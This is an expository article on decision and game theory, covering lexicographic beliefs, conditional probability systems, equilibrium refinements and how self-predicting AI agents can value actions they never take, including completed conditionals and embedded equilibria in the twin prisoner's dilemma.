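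Demski doesn't claim that situations like this are common, and he allows that the problem may be too hard. He uses it to test theories of counterfactual reasoning. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which he considers a much more common problem, but it leaves them open to the troll. A looser connection between an agent's beliefs and what it can prove might get it across the bridge, but he finds that unprincipled, because making the agent better at logic would then make its decisions worse.

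### Counterfactual and conditional expectations

Demski's 2021 post proposes a solution. He first argues that an agent should expect the same results from an action as it would expect on learning that it had taken the action, as in evidential decision theory. Otherwise, he says, someone could offer it a series of bets on which it can only lose.

The argument is roughly this. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and the agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or both. Conditional on taking one box, it expects $10. If it holds the contents fixed, as causal decision theorists do, it expects only $5 from taking one box. A bookmaker offers a contract that pays whatever the agent wins by taking one box, with a refund if it takes both. Before choosing, the agent pays $9.90 for the contract. When choosing, it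 values the contract at $5 and sells it back for $5.10. If it then takes one box, it has lost $4.80 on the two trades, and if it takes both, it has gained nothing.

This doesn't help with impossible options. If the agent is certain to take both boxes, it expects a refund on every bet about taking one, so the bookmaker can't profit from the agent's beliefs about that option.

Demski proposes that the two expectations should agree in practice, but that the agent shouldn't compute one from the other. At the bridge, such an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing might both be 10. The troll's proof supposes that the agent has proved crossing yields -10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation drops, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, and for a good reason, so the bridge would hold. Supposing that the agent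 has proved crossing yields -10 therefore no longer implies that it does, so the proof fails and the two expectations still agree in reality.

Nobody had built such an agent when Demski wrote, as he acknowledges. One obstacle is learning. If an agent takes one box, finds $10 and assumes the contents would have been the same whatever it chose, it will conclude that taking both boxes would have brought it $11, since the other box holds a dollar. It never sees the result of taking both, so this belief can last forever, like the entrant's fear of a fight.

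### Whether one-shot choices need trembles

Commenters on a forum post about testing counterfactual reasoning debated whether exploration belongs in decision-making. The first called it a hack and thought that a good theory should need only the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option. Another asked why, in that case, exploration is part of nearly all algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The answer was that the gambler can use the results of each trial in later rounds, whereas in a choice made only once, exploration only gives the untaken actions a defined value. In a reply that appears in *All of Nisan's Comments + Replies*, the post's author agreed that exploration is a hack, but considered the source of an agent's uncertainty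 a separate question from how to reason about counterfactuals, and was happy to rely on exploration for now.

The distinction between repeated and single choices seems right, but an agent that faces a choice only once may still learn from others' trials. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that a large agent could simulate slightly smaller versions of itself in the five-and-ten problem, let some of them explore, and see what they get. This would work well when the choice is between two real bills. On the troll's bridge, the troll would blow up the bridge under every simulated explorer, and the large agent would learn only what happens to agents that cross as an experiment.

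## Lexicographic beliefs and conditional probability systems

Trembles and exploration both give an excluded move some chance of happening. But a player can also give a move zero probability and still have definite beliefs about what would follow it. Game theorists have two main ways to represent such beliefs without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. A conditional probability system lists what someone would believe after each possible observation, and a lexicographic belief ranks several probability distributions in order of importance.

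### Starting from conditional probabilities

A conditional probability system avoids division by zero by taking the conditional probabilities as given, instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the idea to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, and the rules essentially to a 1955 paper by Alfréd Rényi. For every event U that someone might learn, the system contains a separate set of probabilities given U, which obey three rules:

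1. P(U given U) = 1.
2. The probabilities of events that can't happen together add up in the usual way.
3. If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U). This is the chain rule.

In the three-move centipede, let U contain all of Ann's strategies, X the ones that continue at node 1, and V only "continue, continue". Bob's q is P(V given X). If X has positive probability given U, dividing both sides of the chain rule by that probability gives Bayes' rule. If Bob is certain that Ann will stop at node 1, the chain rule doesn't restrict q, but the system must still include a value for q, and Bob can use it to choose his move.

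The chain rule does restrict what Bob believes after a second surprise. Suppose that in a longer centipede he is certain Ann will stop at her first move. If she continued, he would give probability 0.5 to her continuing at her second move, and 0.1 to her continuing at both her second and her third. Once he has seen her continue twice, he must give probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 to her continuing a third time. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, distinguishes between revising a belief and updating it. Bob has to revise his belief after Ann's first move, which contradicts it, but he only updates the new belief after her second move, which is consistent with it.

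### A ranked list of distributions

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, use a list of probability distributions p₁, p₂, ..., pₖ. The player chooses the option with the highest expected payoff under p₁. If several options tie for the highest, the player compares those under p₂, and so on down the list, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match.

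Their example is a choice between two bets on a die. At level 1, each of the six faces has probability 1/6, and at level 2, each of the twelve edges has probability 1/12. The first bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and the second pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or balances on any edge. At level 1 the bets are worth v/6 and 1/6, so the player takes the first if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, level 2 breaks the tie in favour of the second bet, because only that bet pays if the die balances on an edge.

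No value of v makes this player indifferent. Someone who gave the edges a probability of one in a million would be indifferent at about $1.000006, and would accept slightly more money on face 1 as compensation for losing the edges. The player with two levels would not give up even a tiny fraction of a cent on a face to be paid on an edge, but still considers the edges when the options are equally good on the faces. The Archimedean axiom, one of the standard axioms of expected utility, rules out this pattern, so Blume and colleagues weaken it.

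The entry game shows how this works without trembles. Suppose the two firms choose simultaneously, and the incumbent is certain at level 1 that the entrant stays out and at level 2 that it enters.

| Incumbent's plan | Payoff at level 1 | Payoff at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2 | -1 |
| Accommodate | 2 | 1 |

The incumbent gives entry no probability at level 1, so the plans tie there. Accommodating does better at level 2, so the incumbent chooses it. This reasoning doesn't require the entrant ever to enter by accident.

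A conditional probability system would leave the incumbent indifferent here, as sequential equilibrium does, because the incumbent observes nothing before it chooses. (If the incumbent moves second, as in the original tree, it sees the entry, and the conditional system is enough to break the indifference.) One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. Accommodating weakly dominates fighting in this sense. By contrast with a conditional probability system, a lexicographic belief rules out weakly dominated strategies as long as it has full support, which here means that every possibility has positive probability at some level. Roger Myerson developed conditional probability systems from a theory of preferences in 1986, and Blume and colleagues point out that his theory doesn't guarantee that a player will avoid weakly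 dominated strategies.

### Infinitely more likely

To condition a lexicographic belief on an event, a player discards every level that gives the event probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to each of the others. Suppose Bob's first level gives probability 1 to Ann stopping at once, and his second gives 0.9 to "continue, stop" and 0.1 to "continue, continue". If Ann continues, he drops the first level, and q is 0.1.

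One outcome is infinitely more likely than another if it first appears at an earlier level. For events with several outcomes, Blume and colleagues use a stricter definition based on choices. Event S is infinitely more likely than event T if every preference between two bets that a player would have after learning S would still hold after learning only that S or T has happened, whatever the bets pay in T.

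The stricter definition matters when levels overlap. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails with equal probability at level 1, and heads or on its edge with equal probability at level 2. The player might suspect, for example, that someone has rigged the coin to land heads. Compare a bet that pays 2 on heads with one that pays 1 on heads or tails. They tie at level 1, and the player prefers the first because it is worth 1 at level 2, while the second is worth 0.5. But if the second bet also pays 2 on the edge, its value at level 2 rises to 1.5 and the player prefers it instead. Because the payoff on the edge can reverse the player's preference, "heads or tails" is not infinitely more likely than the edge, even though heads and tails each are.

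If no outcome appears at more than one level, this can't happen. Each level then describes what the player would believe after learning that all the earlier levels were wrong.

### Recovering the equilibria that used trembles

A lexicographic belief can replace a sequence of trembles. With two levels, the mixture (1 - r) × p₁ + r × p₂ gives the second level a small weight r. For any finite set of options, the mixture with a small enough r gives the same ranking as the lexicographic belief wherever that belief strictly prefers one option to another. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) prove this for any number of levels in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*. They also prove that every sequence of trembles in a finite game has a subsequence that can be written as such mixtures, with the weights on the later levels shrinking to zero.

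In their version of equilibrium, each player's first-level belief matches what the others do, and each player's strategy is best given that player's whole list of beliefs. These conditions alone yield exactly the Nash equilibria. In two-player games, adding full support yields exactly the perfect equilibria in which players tremble over whole strategies. Proper equilibrium also requires beliefs to respect preferences, meaning that if one of Ann's strategies is better for her than another, Bob treats the better one as infinitely more likely.

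The equilibrium that Binmore used against backward induction, in which Bob continues with probability one third, meets the first condition but not the second. At the second level of his belief, Bob can assign probability 2/3 to "continue, stop" and 1/3 to "continue, continue", which leaves him indifferent. But if his belief respects Ann's preferences, "continue, continue" must move down to a third level, because it is the worse plan for her. Then q is zero and Bob stops.

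Games with three or more players need two more conditions. Any two players must have the same beliefs about a third, and each player's beliefs about the others must be independent in a strong sense. Blume and colleagues distinguish three notions of independence for lexicographic beliefs, whereas ordinary probability has one. The weakest applies only to the first level. Under it, Charles in Bonanno's game could be certain at the first level that Ann and Bob both choose a, and believe at the second level that both choose b for some common reason. The strongest notion, which perfect and proper equilibrium need, rules this out by making a double deviation infinitely less likely than a single one.

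### Infinitesimals, and when the formats agree

A third format keeps a single probability distribution but allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is one of these, the two-level belief becomes roughly p₁ + ε × p₂, and a third level would get weight ε², which is infinitely smaller than ε. Halpern and Moses note that every ordinary probability distribution differs only infinitesimally from one that gives all outcomes of a game positive probability, so conditioning never requires dividing by zero. If Bob gives probability ε to Ann continuing and 0.1 × ε to her continuing twice, then q is (0.1 × ε) / ε = 0.1.

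With a finite number of possibilities, the formats are closely related:

- **Conditional and lexicographic.** If someone can condition on an event whenever they can condition on some part of it, every conditional probability system matches exactly one lexicographic belief with no overlap between levels. To find a conditional probability, one uses the first level that gives the observed event a positive probability.
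- **Lexicographic with overlap.** These beliefs can express more than a conditional system. Halpern gives an example with two outcomes that are equally likely at level 1, while level 2 puts everything on the first. The player would rather bet on the first outcome if the prizes are equal, but switches to the second for any larger prize, however small the difference. No conditional system produces those choices.
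- **Lexicographic and infinitesimal.** For every belief of one kind there is a belief of the other that ranks all options with ordinary payoffs in the same way.

The condition on what someone can learn is needed. Halpern describes a case with four possibilities, which we can take to be horses in a race. A person has beliefs only about which horse would win if the winner were one of a given pair. C is twice as likely as A, D is as likely as C, B is twice as likely as D, and A is as likely as B. Together, these comparisons make A four times as likely as itself. The chain rule doesn't exclude these beliefs, because no pair is part of another pair. In a game tree, this can't happen to a player who never forgets anything, because any two of the player's possible observations are either separate or nested. Halpern proves that a ranked list then always exists, though there may be more than one.

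With infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimal probabilities are more general than lexicographic ones. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that conditional systems and lexicographic beliefs still match, with a slightly looser rule about overlap, if probabilities add up over infinite lists of separate events. Without that condition, a conditional system can have no matching lexicographic belief. Suppose someone who learned that an unknown whole number was in some finite set would always be certain that it was the largest number in the set. A ranked list would have to place every number after all the larger ones, so no level could be the first to contain a number.

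Infinite cases come up even in small games, because a player may have beliefs about what the other player believes, about what the other player thinks the first believes, and so on. Game theorists call all of these beliefs together the player's type, and a game with three moves can have infinitely many types.

### Caution against belief in rationality

A cautious player doesn't rule out anything the others might do. In the entry game with simultaneous moves, a cautious incumbent never fights, because it always considers entry possible. So an entrant that believes the incumbent is cautious and rational should assign probability zero to fighting. But if the entrant is cautious too, it should assign fighting a positive probability. Larry Samuelson drew attention to this conflict in 1992.

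With a lexicographic belief the entrant can do both, by putting accommodation at level 1 and fighting at level 2. It then enters, because at level 1 entering is worth 1 and staying out is worth 0.

Permissibility turns this into a general solution. Liu (2018), in *Ordered Kripke Model, Permissibility, and Convergence of Probabilistic Kripke Model*, sets out the definition. A strategy is permissible if it is best for some type that meets these conditions:

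1. Caution: for every type of opponent it considers possible, it gives every strategy positive probability at some level.
2. Primary belief in rationality: its first level contains only opponents whose strategies are best given their own beliefs.
3. It considers possible only opponents who also meet the first two conditions, who consider possible only opponents who meet them, and so on.

Geir Asheim and Martin Dufwenberg proved that we can find the permissible strategies with a simple procedure that Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had proposed earlier. We remove all weakly dominated strategies once, then remove only strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, until no strictly dominated ones are left.

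In the centipede game, the first round of elimination removes Ann's strategy "continue, continue", because "continue, stop" is never worse for her and is better if Bob continues. Against Ann's remaining strategies, continuing is never better for Bob than stopping. But the two give him the same payoff if Ann stops at once, so continuing is not strictly dominated and survives. "Continue, stop" also survives, because it is Ann's best strategy if she expects Bob to continue.

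Permissibility therefore allows play to continue past node 1. Bob must believe at level 1 that Ann is rational, which he does by expecting her to stop. His lower levels can come in any order, so he may consider "continue, continue" infinitely more likely than "continue, stop", even though "continue, continue" is never rational for a cautious Ann.

### Assuming that others are rational

*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) also restricts the lower levels. In the paper's terminology, a player who rules nothing out *assumes* an event if he considers everything in it infinitely more likely than everything outside it. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he considers every rational combination of a strategy and a type for Ann infinitely more likely than every irrational one. A combination is rational if the type is cautious and the strategy is best given that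 type's beliefs.

This stops Ann at node 1. "Continue, stop" is rational for her only if she expects Bob to continue. Suppose she does, and Bob considers her type possible. "Continue, stop" is then rational for one of the types he considers, while "continue, continue" is irrational for all of them. If he assumes that Ann is rational, he must rank "continue, stop" above "continue, continue", so q is zero and he stops. Ann therefore can't expect Bob to continue if she assumes both that he is rational and that he assumes she is rational.

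Bob's plan depends on which types of Ann he considers possible. If all of them expect him to stop, both of Ann's plans that continue at node 1 are irrational. Bob can then rank those plans in either order, and may plan to continue at node 2, which he never reaches. If he also considers a type that expects him to continue, he has to stop. Brandenburger and colleagues call a collection of types complete if it includes every possible cautious belief and at least one type that isn't cautious. They include the incautious type because a cautious player, who considers everything possible, should also consider it possible that the opponent is incautious.

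They then ask what follows if everyone is rational, assumes that the others are rational, assumes that the others are rational and assume this, and so on without end. They call this common assumption of rationality, and prove three main results:

1. For any collection of types, the strategies that players can choose under common assumption of rationality form what the paper calls a self-admissible set. No strategy in the set is weakly dominated, either in the whole game or when the opponent is limited to strategies in the set. (A further condition covers strategies that are equivalent to a mixture of others.) Every such set arises from some collection of types, and every game has at least one.
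2. If the collection is complete, m layers of assumption correspond exactly to m + 1 rounds of removing all weakly dominated strategies.
3. If the collection is complete and also continuous, meaning that types that are close together have similar beliefs, common assumption of rationality is impossible, unless the players don't care what happens.

The third result follows from the finite number of levels in a lexicographic belief. Each further layer describes a smaller set of opponents, whom Ann must regard as infinitely more likely than the ones it excludes. In a complete and continuous collection, each layer needs a new level above the previous ones, so Ann eventually runs out of levels.

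A finite number of layers is enough for any given finite game. In the centipede, three rounds of elimination remove "continue, continue", then Bob's plan to continue, then "continue, stop", so two layers of assumption give the backward induction outcome. The impossibility result concerns infinitely many layers, which would have provided a single condition for every game.

*Common Assumption of Rationality* (Keisler and Lee, 2023) shows that even the endless version is possible in some complete collections that aren't continuous. Whenever it is possible in a complete collection, players choose exactly the strategies that survive every round of elimination. Some of these collections contain the same beliefs about beliefs as continuous ones in which the endless version is impossible, so having too many possible beliefs can't fully explain the impossibility. The difference is how finely one divides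 an infinite set of types into parts that each need positive probability at some level. With a finer division, a player must be more cautious to count as assuming anything. But the collection Keisler and Lee construct depends on the game, and they leave open whether one collection could work for all games with the same strategies.

Others changed the definition of assumption. Keisler and Lee report that Yang (2015) required positive probability only for parts that differ in the opponent's strategy. With this change, the endless version is possible in a complete and continuous collection and still results in the same strategies, and one model works for all games with the same strategy sets. The weaker requirement seems to lose little, since Bob's payoff depends on what Ann does and not on the details of her beliefs. De Vito uses a related notion in game trees, combining a conditional system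 with infinitesimal probabilities so that players stay cautious after every observation. His version also selects the strategies that survive repeated elimination.

### Two beliefs about the ten-dollar bill

Suppose an agent must choose between a genuine five-dollar bill and a genuine ten-dollar bill, and has a two-level belief about which it will take and what it will get. At level 1, it believes it will take the five and get $5. To value the ten, it conditions on taking it, which discards level 1 and leaves level 2.

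| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Value of the 5 | Value of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected agent | takes 5, gets $5 | takes 10, gets $10 | $5 | $10 | 10 |
| Stuck agent | takes 5, gets $5 | takes 10, gets $0 | $5 | $0 | 5 |

When the corrected agent takes the 10, it learns that its first level was wrong about its own choice. It can then swap the two levels. After the swap, it expects to take the 10, still values the bills at $5 and $10, and has no reason to change its mind.

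The stuck agent takes the 5, as it expected. Its beliefs obey all three rules for conditional probabilities, and nothing it observes will contradict them. Allowing infinitesimal probabilities doesn't help. Suppose the agent assigns an infinitesimal probability ε to taking the 10, and the same ε to taking the 10 and getting nothing. Then its probability of getting nothing, given that it takes the 10, is ε / ε = 1.

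Both agents' beliefs pass the first of the three tests for valuing impossible options, because every option has a defined value. They can also pass the third. If the stuck agent's levels were reversed, so that it expected to take the 10 and get nothing, it would still value the 5 at $5 and the 10 at $0, and would switch to the 5. But the stuck agent fails the second test, because its value for the 10 is wrong.

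Making the agent more cautious doesn't change its choice. We could add a third level to its beliefs, on which it takes the 10 and gets $10, so that it no longer rules out the truth. But when it conditions on taking the 10, the second level still comes first, and $0 is less than $5, so the agent never consults the third. It would take the 10 only if the second and third levels were swapped, or if it put them on the same level and gave the genuine bill a probability above one half.

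Assuming rationality doesn't help the stuck agent either. Bob can use that assumption to order Ann's strategies because he knows the payoffs at the end of the tree, so he can tell that "continue, continue" is never a rational plan for a cautious Ann. The stuck agent already counts as rational, since it takes the bill it values more, but it is wrong about a payoff.

Blume and colleagues avoid this problem by defining distributions over states of the world, which don't include the decision-maker's own act, and giving every act a payoff in every state. In the choice between the bills, the states would be "the ten is genuine" and "the ten is fake". If the agent put "genuine" at level 1, the ten would be worth $10 at that level and the agent would take it, whatever it expected to do. The stuck agent's list instead ties the bill being worthless to the agent taking it. A designer who knows that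 the bills don't depend on the act can separate the two by hand. Otherwise the agent needs a rule for filling in its second level, such as a completed conditional, which takes the limit of predictions from full-support models.

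## Defining an AI agent's beliefs about actions of probability zero

An agent that always takes a five-dollar bill instead of a ten-dollar bill needs a rule for what to believe about taking the ten. Meulemans and colleagues propose one, the completed conditional, in their theory of agents that predict their own actions. They also work out how agents with such beliefs would treat each other, which makes this the most developed attempt so far to apply off-equilibrium reasoning to AI agents.

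### An agent inside its own model

Most learning agents model only the world outside them. Meulemans and colleagues think this fails when other agents in that world are predicting the learner, because an accurate model of those agents has to include what they believe about it. Their agent therefore averages over hypotheses about whole universes, itself included, to get a single model. Unlike an ordinary learner, it updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions are evidence about the other agents in its universe. It chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, using the model's predictions of what would follow each action and ignoring the model's predictions of which action it will take.

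As long as the agent keeps some uncertainty about what it will do, it gives even the actions it never takes a probability above zero, so it can still calculate what to expect from them. But an equilibrium describes the limit of learning, where the probability of those actions is zero and the calculation is undefined.

### Completed conditionals

Let v be the model that the agent approaches in the limit. A conditional completion of v adds a prediction for every action that v excludes. To find one, we take a sequence of models v₁, v₂, ... that approaches v, where each model in the sequence gives every possible history a probability above zero. The completed conditional is the limit of their predictions:

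v(e given h and a) = limit of vᵣ(e given h and a) as r grows

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, and e is what the agent observes next. Kreps and Wilson used the same method to give players beliefs about each other's unexpected moves, and here it applies to the agent's own move. As in their theory, different sequences can lead to different answers, because the definition requires only that the chosen sequence have a limit.

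Meulemans and colleagues also give a more specific recipe. They take a second model q, which gives every history positive probability, and mix a little of it into v:

p = (1 - ε) × v + ε × q

As ε goes to zero, p's prediction for an action approaches v's prediction if v gives the action positive probability, and equals q's prediction otherwise. Suppose that under v the agent takes the five and gets $5, while under q it picks a bill at random and the ten is genuine with probability 0.9. Under p, the agent then takes the ten with probability 0.5ε and takes a genuine ten with probability 0.45ε. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.9 for every ε, so taking the ten has an expected value of $9. q's prediction for the five has no effect in the limit.

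This amounts to a lexicographic belief with v at level 1 and q at level 2, although Meulemans and colleagues present it as a limit of mixtures. The one small difference is that an agent with a lexicographic belief would also use q to break ties between actions that v allows, while the limit loses that information.

The recipe gives every action a value, but the value of an excluded action comes entirely from q. If q wrongly implies that tens are fake, the agent keeps taking fives and never learns that tens are real. If it had been in the habit of taking tens, v would have reflected their true value of $10. The value of the ten then depends on whether the agent expects to take it, which violates the third test for valuing impossible options.

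### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the copies, Ann and Bob, are certain that both will cooperate. To check whether this is stable, we need to know what Ann would get by defecting, but v assigns probability zero to her defecting.

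Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with models in which both cooperate with probability 1 - ε and both defect with probability ε. The copies deviate only together, so if Ann defects, Bob does too. Defecting is worth 1 to her and cooperating is worth 2, however small ε is. (Strictly, the models should also give mismatched moves some probability, but if it is as small as ε², the limit is the same.)

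Selten's independent trembles give a different answer. If each copy independently slips with probability ε, then Bob still cooperates with probability 1 - ε when Ann defects. Defecting is worth 3(1 - ε) + ε = 3 - 2ε, which approaches 3 as ε goes to 0.

| How the copies deviate | Chance that Bob defects if Ann does | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 1 | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
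| Independently | 0 | 2 | 3 | defect |
| Together in a share s of Ann's deviations | s | 2 | 3 - 2s | cooperate if s is above one half |

All three rows assume certainty that both copies will cooperate, so no observation made while they cooperate can show which row is right. The last row has the same formula as the game with translucent players, where Bob might notice Ann's decision to defect and respond to it. Here Bob notices nothing, and their choices are linked because one program makes both.

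If the copies always deviate together, mutual defection isn't stable, because two copies that expected to defect would still value cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, so they would switch. If they deviate independently, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that in repeated games, if the completed conditionals treat other agents' moves as independent of one's own, the resulting play is the same as in some Nash equilibrium.

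### How two copies could learn to cooperate

In another example, the copies don't know that they are copies. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being identical to it. If the other is not identical, it believes the other's strategy was drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic strategies. Since the two really are identical, they always make the same move.

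Against a copy, cooperating pays 1 more than defecting. Against a separate draw, it pays 1 less. So each agent cooperates as soon as it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the pool would have made all the moves so far. If the agents are copies, one draw has to fit those moves, and if they aren't, two draws have to fit. By Bayes' rule,

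P(copy) = αm / (αm + (1 - α)m²) = α / (α + (1 - α)m)

Suppose α is 0.1 and each of the first four rounds of mutual defection rules out half of the remaining strategies.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | P(copy) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both cooperate for good. Four rounds of defecting in step have persuaded them that they are alike.

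The outcome depends on the pool of strategies. If a fifth of them always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.2 and P(copy) never rises above 0.36, so the agents defect forever. Their play would be the same whether they were copies or unrelated agents that always defect.

Once the agents have settled on cooperating, each gives its own defection a probability that shrinks towards zero, but still expects that if it defected, the other would defect with a probability close to P(copy). The agent's initial beliefs and experience determine the completed conditional, so no outsider has to supply q in this example. But neither agent ever tests this conditional, because neither defects again.

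An ordinary learner with no self-model can also end up cooperating if it gives enough weight to the possibility that its environment copies its moves. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this learner wrongly thinks its own cooperation causes the other agent to cooperate. But it makes the same predictions as the agent that thinks it has met a copy of itself.

### What such agents converge to

The theory has two main equilibrium concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own model and completed conditionals, and the model correctly predicts what happens. Agents may hold different beliefs about actions that nobody takes. In an embedded equilibrium, all agents know everyone's policy and use the same q for the excluded actions. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if they deviate together under q. Every Nash equilibrium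 is also an embedded equilibrium, with a q that holds the other agents' strategies fixed.

Three theorems describe what learning leads to. They all require a grain of uncertainty and also a grain of truth, which means the agent's initial beliefs give positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself.

| Setting | Further condition | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game in which agents see all moves and know their own payoffs | none | a subjective embedded equilibrium |
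| The same | all agents have the same model | an embedded equilibrium |
| Any environment, with private observations and unknown rewards | none | a subjective embedded equilibrium in which the agents' private histories may be correlated |

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian learners with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Their proof does not need to assume shared beliefs because every subjective equilibrium of the kind they study leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues show that the corresponding claim is false for agents that predict themselves, since some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

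The result for general environments guarantees very little, because Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Two agents that burn a dollar every morning would be in equilibrium if each believed that stopping would bring disaster. Ordinary learners can also get stuck because of dogmatic priors like this, but an agent that predicts its own actions can get stuck in another way. It can take the mere fact of deviating as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, even if it fears nothing in particular about the outside world. The agent that associated taking tens with fake bills made this mistake.

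The agent would avoid that mistake if it updated only on observations, as causal decision theory recommends. It would remain 99 per cent confident that the bills are genuine even when it considered taking a ten, provided that each hypothesis specified what a ten would pay. But it would also defect against its twin, because it would no longer treat its own choice as evidence about the twin's. Anyone who wants the agent to cooperate without wrongly distrusting tens has to specify which facts its action is evidence about.

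These theorems assume that agents plan indefinitely far ahead. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that plan only a few steps ahead and assume they will then behave as their self-model predicts. Such an agent might reject a good action because it expects to blunder in the unfamiliar situation that follows. The proof that these agents eventually plan as well as far-sighted ones needs the extra condition that the expected loss from the agent's own later behaviour is not much greater after an arbitrary action than after its usual ones. A universal prior, which favours simple programs as AIXI's does, can violate this condition. The agent may then stay short-sighted forever, even with a grain of truth.

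### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The embedded equilibrium builds on an idea of Wolfgang Spohn, who also argued that deliberating agents have no probabilities for their own options. According to *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024), Spohn introduced the dependency equilibrium in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff conditional on that player taking it.

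Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and reach each mismatched outcome with probability 1/8. If Ann cooperates, Bob does too with probability 3/4, so her expected payoff is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If she defects, Bob cooperates with probability 1/4, so her expected payoff is 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. Neither action is better for her, and the same is true for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

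It is one of infinitely many dependency equilibria. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn's warning that calculating them "seems to be a messy business", then describes them with systems of polynomial equations. For two players with two actions each, they typically form a curve, whereas a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a compromise between the two concepts, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on each other. A designer who knew which agents shared code could use such a graph to narrow down q.

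Spohn's definition of dependency equilibrium also involves division by zero when an action has probability zero, so it uses a limit in that case. Portakal and Windisch propose two alternative definitions for such cases. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under one slightly stricter definition, some Nash equilibria no longer count as dependency equilibria.

Meulemans and colleagues go beyond Spohn by requiring that, in an embedded equilibrium, agents who choose separately actually produce the outcomes the model predicts. Ann and Bob can't produce the distribution above by randomizing separately, but they could if they first received correlated private messages. Adding such messages makes every dependency equilibrium a form of embedded equilibrium. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, introduced in 1974, also uses messages. An agent who disobeys its message in Aumann's equilibrium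 expects the others to keep obeying theirs, whereas in an embedded equilibrium it uses q to work out what they would do.

### Who supplies q

In an embedded equilibrium, q comes from outside the agents. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that nature might determine it, as with relatives who share genes, or that a designer might, as when a program trains by playing against itself.

Meulemans and colleagues interpret an agent that considers an excluded action as inferring that it lives in a different universe from the one it thought was real. This resembles Jessica Taylor's proposal that the agent's source code would have been different. They see it as an advantage over functional decision theory, which needs an account of what would follow if a known program gave an output that it doesn't give. Their agent is only unsure which program it is. But, as with Taylor's proposal, something has to specify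 what else would be different, and here q does so by describing the alternative universes.

There are two reasons to let q link the agents. First, many AI agents will be alike, since they may come from the same base model or have separately found the same solution to a problem. Second, a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses should take the possibility of copies seriously.

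Simplicity alone does not favour the copy hypothesis. Imagine a million equally simple strategies, each with a weight of one in a million. A universe with two copies of a particular strategy then has a weight of about one in a million, and a universe with two particular strategies drawn separately has a weight of about one in a million million. But there are a million universes with copies and a million million with separate draws, so the two hypotheses have about equal weight overall. Any evidence for copies therefore has to come from shared behaviour, and it can build up fast if the behaviour is unusual, because few strategies then produce it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always links the agent to its environment to some extent, but their proof doesn't establish what the link implies for a particular action that the agent never takes.

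Suppose the twins run on two separate computers. If only a fault in its own hardware could make either twin defect, realistic trembles are independent, and defecting is worth 3. If we instead suppose that the program decided to defect, both copies would defect, and defecting is worth 1. The completed conditional makes the disagreement between functional and causal decision theorists precise but does not settle it. Functional decision theorists would choose the second q, while causal decision theorists would hold the other copy's move fixed and choose the first.

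### Full support without a grain of truth

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, treats its own actions as inputs to the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called Joint AIXI, which predicts actions and observations together as one sequence. Its model mixes all the programs that could generate such a sequence. Every finite history has positive probability because some program prints it. Joint AIXI therefore has full support without added trembles.

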